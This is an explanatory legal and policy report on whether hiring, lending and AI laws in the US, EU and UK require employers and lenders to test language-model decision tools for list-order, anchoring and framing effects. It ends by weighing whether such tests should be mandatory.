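As of December 2026, none of the main laws on hiring, lending or AI in the United States or the European Union requires employers or lenders to test a model for the effects of list order, anchoring or framing. The bias tests that laws do require usually compare groups defined by protected characteristics. Some broader duties could cover tests for order, anchoring and framing effects, particularly the EU's requirement that certain AI systems be robust, which does not apply until December 2, 2027.

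| Rule or standard | Position in December 2026 | What it requires | Would a test of list order count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Yearly impact ratios from an independent auditor | No, but the auditor may add one |
| Title VII (federal employment law) | In force, with less federal enforcement | No test before use | Only as evidence in a dispute |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to start January 1, 2027 | Notices and explanations | Only as a check on the explanation |
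| Regulation B (federal credit rules) | In force, as amended in 2026 | Accurate reasons for refusal | Only as a check on the reasons |
| US guidance on banks' models | Not enforceable, excludes generative AI | Nothing | A bank may choose to run one |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from December 2, 2027 | Tests by the system's provider | Probably, under robustness |
| NIST SP 1270 and ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Voluntary | Nothing | Not among their bias measures |

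### New York City's audit law

The best-known law requiring audits of hiring software is Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

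The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment. Under the city's rules, software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters treat a model's score as one of several equally important factors may therefore not need an audit.

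The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, such as Black women. If the tool selects candidates, these are ratios of selection rates. If it gives scores, the rules use a scoring rate instead, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample:

impact ratio = scoring rate of the group / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

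The city sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure could help an applicant who sues for discrimination.

The scoring rate cannot detect a bias that shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose the median among 400 applicants is 64, and 110 of the 200 men and 90 of the 200 women score above it. The scoring rates are 55% and 45%, and the ratio for women is 0.82. If a stray line about an earlier rejection lowers every score by ten points, the median falls to 54, but the same 200 people score above it and the ratio stays at 0.82. An employer with a pass mark of 60 would now reject everyone who had scored between 60 and 69.

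The law sets only the minimum content of an audit, so an auditor could add paired tests for order or anchoring effects, but these could not replace the required ratios.

Compliance appears to be poor. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 18 of the 391 employers they checked had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about their tools. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking it.

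The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and found it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the responsible city department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had the most trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's summary reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department's reviews of the audits were inadequate, but that it has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

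### Federal employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, does not require employers to audit a hiring tool before using it. It does allow applicants to sue over disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking procedure disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The applicant must show that a particular procedure causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the applicant can win by identifying an effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refused to adopt.

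The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule also describe how an employer can validate a procedure by showing that it measures or predicts something needed for the job. They do not require validation if there is no adverse impact, so an employer could use a screener that always picks the first candidate from a shuffled list and never have to validate it.

If there is a disparity, a test of list order could matter to both sides. The guidelines treat reliability as a concern in some validation studies, and a procedure whose results change with the order of the list is not very reliable. An applicant could also use the test to argue that shuffling the list, or scoring people one at a time, was the fairer alternative.

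Federal agencies are withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, directs the EEOC to remove disparate-impact claims from its work. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that this makes it difficult for the agency to pursue hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*, the agency prioritizes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic) in its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029.

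On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. But the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it, and is not a court ruling or a change in the statute, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out. Applicants can still bring private claims and claims under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

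Former EEOC leaders have published a reply, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated these provisions as enforceable and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. They also object to the opinion's standard of proof, which presumes that selection procedures are job-related and allows challenges only to those with "no plausible job-relatedness".

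Applicants might be able to challenge order effects even under that standard. If an employer lists applicants by surname and its model favours the first few, applicants from a group whose names tend to come later could argue that alphabetical order has no plausible connection with the job. They would need a paired test to show that the order affected the model's choices.

Two other planned federal changes would affect demographic audits. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC's planned rescission of its part of the validation guidelines, projected to take effect in January 2027, would remove the standard method of proving business necessity, but employers would still have to prove it. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers count their staff by job category, sex and race. Local Law 144 uses that report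 to define its race and sex categories, so New York City may have to rewrite the definition if the report ends.

### Colorado, Illinois and California

Colorado nearly had a much broader requirement. Its 2024 AI Act was due to start on June 30, 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, so the original law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement drops the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Those assessments would have been the natural place to test for any kind of bias. Goodwin attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own AI rules.

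Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. For employers, these include decisions on hiring, promotion and pay (Proskauer, 2026). A company must notify applicants before using such a tool. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language and explain the technology's part in it (Bright Defense, *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, 2026). An adverse outcome is one that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them materially worse terms (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026).

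The January 1, 2027, start date is uncertain. Skadden says it depends on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The duty to explain decisions to applicants gives companies a practical reason to run paired tests, though it does not require them. Models often leave out what influenced their decisions, so a company that copies a model's explanation into its letter may give the applicant a false explanation.

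Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring and other employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect on protected groups. Employers have to tell applicants that they use AI, but they do not have to audit it.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, don't require an audit either, but they make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The quality and scope of the tests and the employer's response to the results are relevant too. Under the state's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which apply from January 2027, an employer doesn't have to offer applicants an opt-out from automated hiring if, among other conditions, the tool works for the employer's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A tool that changes its choice whenever the same candidates are listed in a different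 order arguably doesn't work for finding the best candidate, but the regulations don't mention list order.

### Credit discrimination and the reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. According to NCLC, a group of consumer lawyers, the regulation had contained an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that removes the test, effective July 21, and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change (Husch Blackwell, 2026).

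Courts may not accept this reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Mortgage lenders must also follow the Fair Housing Act, which does allow disparate-impact claims, as the Supreme Court ruled in 2015. Still, lenders now have less reason to compare approval rates between groups. Correspondence tests remain relevant because a model that refuses a loan when only the applicant's name changes appears to treat people differently by race.

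Regulation B requires lenders to validate a model in only one case. A lender may use age in a credit scoring system only if it developed and validated the system with accepted statistical methods and revalidates it periodically. Even then, the lender may not score applicants aged 62 or over lower because of their age. Any other way of judging applicants is a "judgmental system", with stricter limits on the use of age. A general-purpose language model that reads a file and gives an opinion would probably fall into this second category. Even where the requirement applies, validation is meant to show that the scores predict repayment, and a system could do that fairly well on average and still be prone to anchoring.

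The duty to explain refusals is more promising. A lender must notify an applicant of a refusal, normally within 30 days of a complete application, and either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a credit scoring system must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant might not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

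Suppose a model refuses a loan and cites the applicant's debts, but the software had also copied a low score from an earlier stage into the prompt. The lender reruns the file 20 times with the score and 20 times without it. The model approves the loan 3 times with the score and 17 times without it. The debts were the same in every run, so a refusal letter that mentioned only the debts would be hard to defend as accurate. The regulation does not require this test, but it is difficult to see how lenders could be sure of the reasons without something like it.

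### Bank supervisors' guidance on models

American bank supervisors came closest to describing a paired test in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. It recommended that banks check, where appropriate, how small changes in a model's inputs affect its output. For a language model, a reasonable way to do this would have been to add an irrelevant sentence to a loan file and compare the decisions with and without it.

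The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on April 17, replaced SR 11-7. The agencies excluded generative AI from the new guidance because the technology is novel and changing quickly. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The bulletin also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

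Sullivan & Cromwell note that generative AI remains subject to the risk-management expectations that apply to banks in general. A bank therefore can't assume it may leave a language model untested. But those expectations do not specify a test for order, anchoring or framing effects.

In November 2026 the OCC published a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. Following a recent executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, including ordinary systems. The OCC (2026) recommends basing the strength of controls on the possible consequences of a failure rather than on how sophisticated the technology is, so a simple model that decides on loans could need more testing than an advanced one that drafts internal memos.

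Parts of the OCC's framework are well suited to cognitive-bias tests. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adapt its validation to how much a model's answers vary, and may monitor both average performance and rare failures that could do serious harm. An examiner could use this to ask whether a bank's loan decisions change with the wording of the prompt. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

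Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's AI guidance for leaving banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. It wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

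State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own guide to AI examinations in September. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the guide as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It does the same for systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but not for those that assess companies. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2, 2027.

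Most of the duties fall on the provider, normally the company that develops the system. But an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to screen applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system. Providers of hiring and credit systems can check their own compliance, without the outside auditor that employers need in New York City.

Article 9 requires tests before a system goes on the market, using metrics and thresholds the provider defined in advance. It does not list the metrics. Articles 10, 14 and 15 deal more directly with bias and errors.

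Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a system. The provider must examine these data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against them. The rule mainly concerns demographic bias and data, so it would be hard to apply to a model that favours the first applicant because of how its attention works, or to one influenced by an anchor in an employer's prompt.

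Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is their own tendency to trust the machine too much, so testing the model alone would not address it. Reviewers can be aware of this tendency and still have it. An experiment with planted errors would show whether the oversight works, but the Act does not require providers to measure how often reviewers accept bad recommendations.

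The best legal basis for testing order and framing effects is Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. A model that approves a loan when the question is "Approve?" and refuses it when the question is "Decline?" is inconsistent in the ordinary sense of the word. On this reading, a provider that never tested different orders or wordings would have trouble showing that its system was robust. But a provider could reply that the article concerns technical faults and that its system always uses the same wording, and the Act's text doesn't settle which reading is right.

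Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. A model that consults a lender's archive of wrongful refusals poses much the same risk, but it may not count as a system that learns if it only looks up old cases without further training.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice suggested that a company might comply by telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender could find this out with a paired test, by changing the income in an applicant's file and running it again. But the ruling concerns personal data, which doesn't include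 the order of a list or the wording of a question, so a lender could give a complete answer without mentioning either.

### What the standards mean by cognitive bias

Two widely cited standards documents discuss people's cognitive biases at some length. A company that follows them might wrongly assume it has also covered tests for such biases in language models.

NIST Special Publication 1270 (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides bias in AI into systemic, statistical and human bias. The human biases, which include anchoring and trusting automated systems too much, are those of the people and organisations that design, commission and use AI. For example, a developer could anchor on the first dataset that seemed to work. The document also lists ranking bias, but this refers to people paying most attention to the results at the top of a list, not to a model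 favouring the first candidate it reads.

ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report from 2021, defines human cognitive bias as bias that occurs when people process and interpret information. It treats this as one source of unwanted bias in AI, along with data and engineering decisions. For instance, a developer's confirmation bias might affect which data the team collects. The report's measures compare error rates and outcomes between groups. An auditor who followed the report could trace a demographic gap to the developers' assumptions but would have no reason to test whether reversing a list of candidates changes the model's decision.

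Neither document is binding. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a better basis for testing because it recommends showing that a system is valid and reliable before use. Paired tests would help show this.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to accompany the AI Act, including one on managing bias (prEN 18283) and another on accuracy and robustness. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal duties the standard covers. If the robustness standard included a check for the effects of changes in order and wording, many providers would run it without any amendment to the Act, but otherwise they could meet the standard without running such a check.

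In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority has published a pilot study of demographic bias in language-processing software and an experiment on how consumers understand explanations of AI credit decisions. Neither tests whether a lending model's decisions change with order, anchors or framing. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has had principles on model risk since May 2024. It expects the banks they cover to test how models behave. A paired test would fit that expectation, but the principles do not mention cognitive biases in a model's output.

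### Whether the tests should be mandatory

Applicants cannot discover a cognitive bias because they never see the prompt or the list, and a refusal caused by list order looks like any other refusal. Employers and lenders could look for such biases, but the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that many have not even checked for more familiar problems. A mandatory test would make them check for cognitive biases too.

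Many applicants don't state their race, which is a practical problem for demographic audits but not for order tests, because an employer can reverse a list of applicants without knowing anything about them. The Justice Department's constitutional objection doesn't apply to order tests either, because nobody can improve the result by favouring a racial group.

The computing cost is modest, as the tests by Malberg and colleagues showed. Most of the expense would be staff time for choosing files, checking the edits and interpreting the results. An employer would also have to repeat the work after every change to the model or prompt. That may be reasonable for a bank with thousands of applications a month. For a company that hires five people a year, it would make more sense for the supplier to run the tests on typical files and publish the results, even though the model might behave differently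 with the company's own prompt.

Disagreement about how to measure cognitive biases is a more serious obstacle to requiring tests. Two published formulas for anchoring can rank the same answers in opposite orders, and models differ in whether they favour the first or the last candidate. Nobody has established how large an effect is tolerable. If a regulator required a single "cognitive bias score" now, it would have to choose among methods that researchers have not reconciled, and suppliers would have an incentive to train their models on the chosen test.

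Local Law 144 shows how a required audit can become a formality. It gives the employer a good deal of control over whether it needs an audit at all, and the city seldom checked. Cognitive-bias tests would be easy to weaken in another way. In the earlier example, a sentence about a previous approval moved 60 of 1,000 loan decisions towards approval and 30 towards refusal, which gave a McNemar statistic of 10. If the lender tested only 100 files and found the same rates, the split would be 6 to 3:

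(6 − 3)² / (6 + 3) = 1

This is far below the threshold of 3.84, so the lender could truthfully report that it had found no significant bias. To prevent this, a rule would have to require either a minimum number of files or a confidence interval. With 1,000 files, the 95% interval for the net shift of three percentage points runs from about 1 to 5 points. With 100, it runs from about −3 to 9, so a reader can see that the test was too small to rule out a large effect.

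A company might also advertise that list order doesn't affect its system's decisions as proof that the system is fair, so the new tests for cognitive biases would have to supplement demographic audits.

On balance, there is a good case for requiring a few narrow tests, but a weak one for requiring a general audit of cognitive bias. The best candidates are tests of whether decisions change with list order or with opposite wordings of the same question, because hardly anyone would defend a decision that depended on either. A large employer or lender could run its own past files through the model in several orders, or under both wordings, and report how many decisions changed in each direction. It would also report how many changed when the same input was run again. Reporting raw counts would avoid the dispute over scoring formulas, and the regulator could see what results are typical before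 setting a pass mark.

A fixed rule is less suitable for anchoring, because someone has to judge case by case whether an earlier score or a past decision is relevant. Supervisors could instead ask companies to list what their software adds to the prompt besides the application, justify each item, and test the ones they can't justify.
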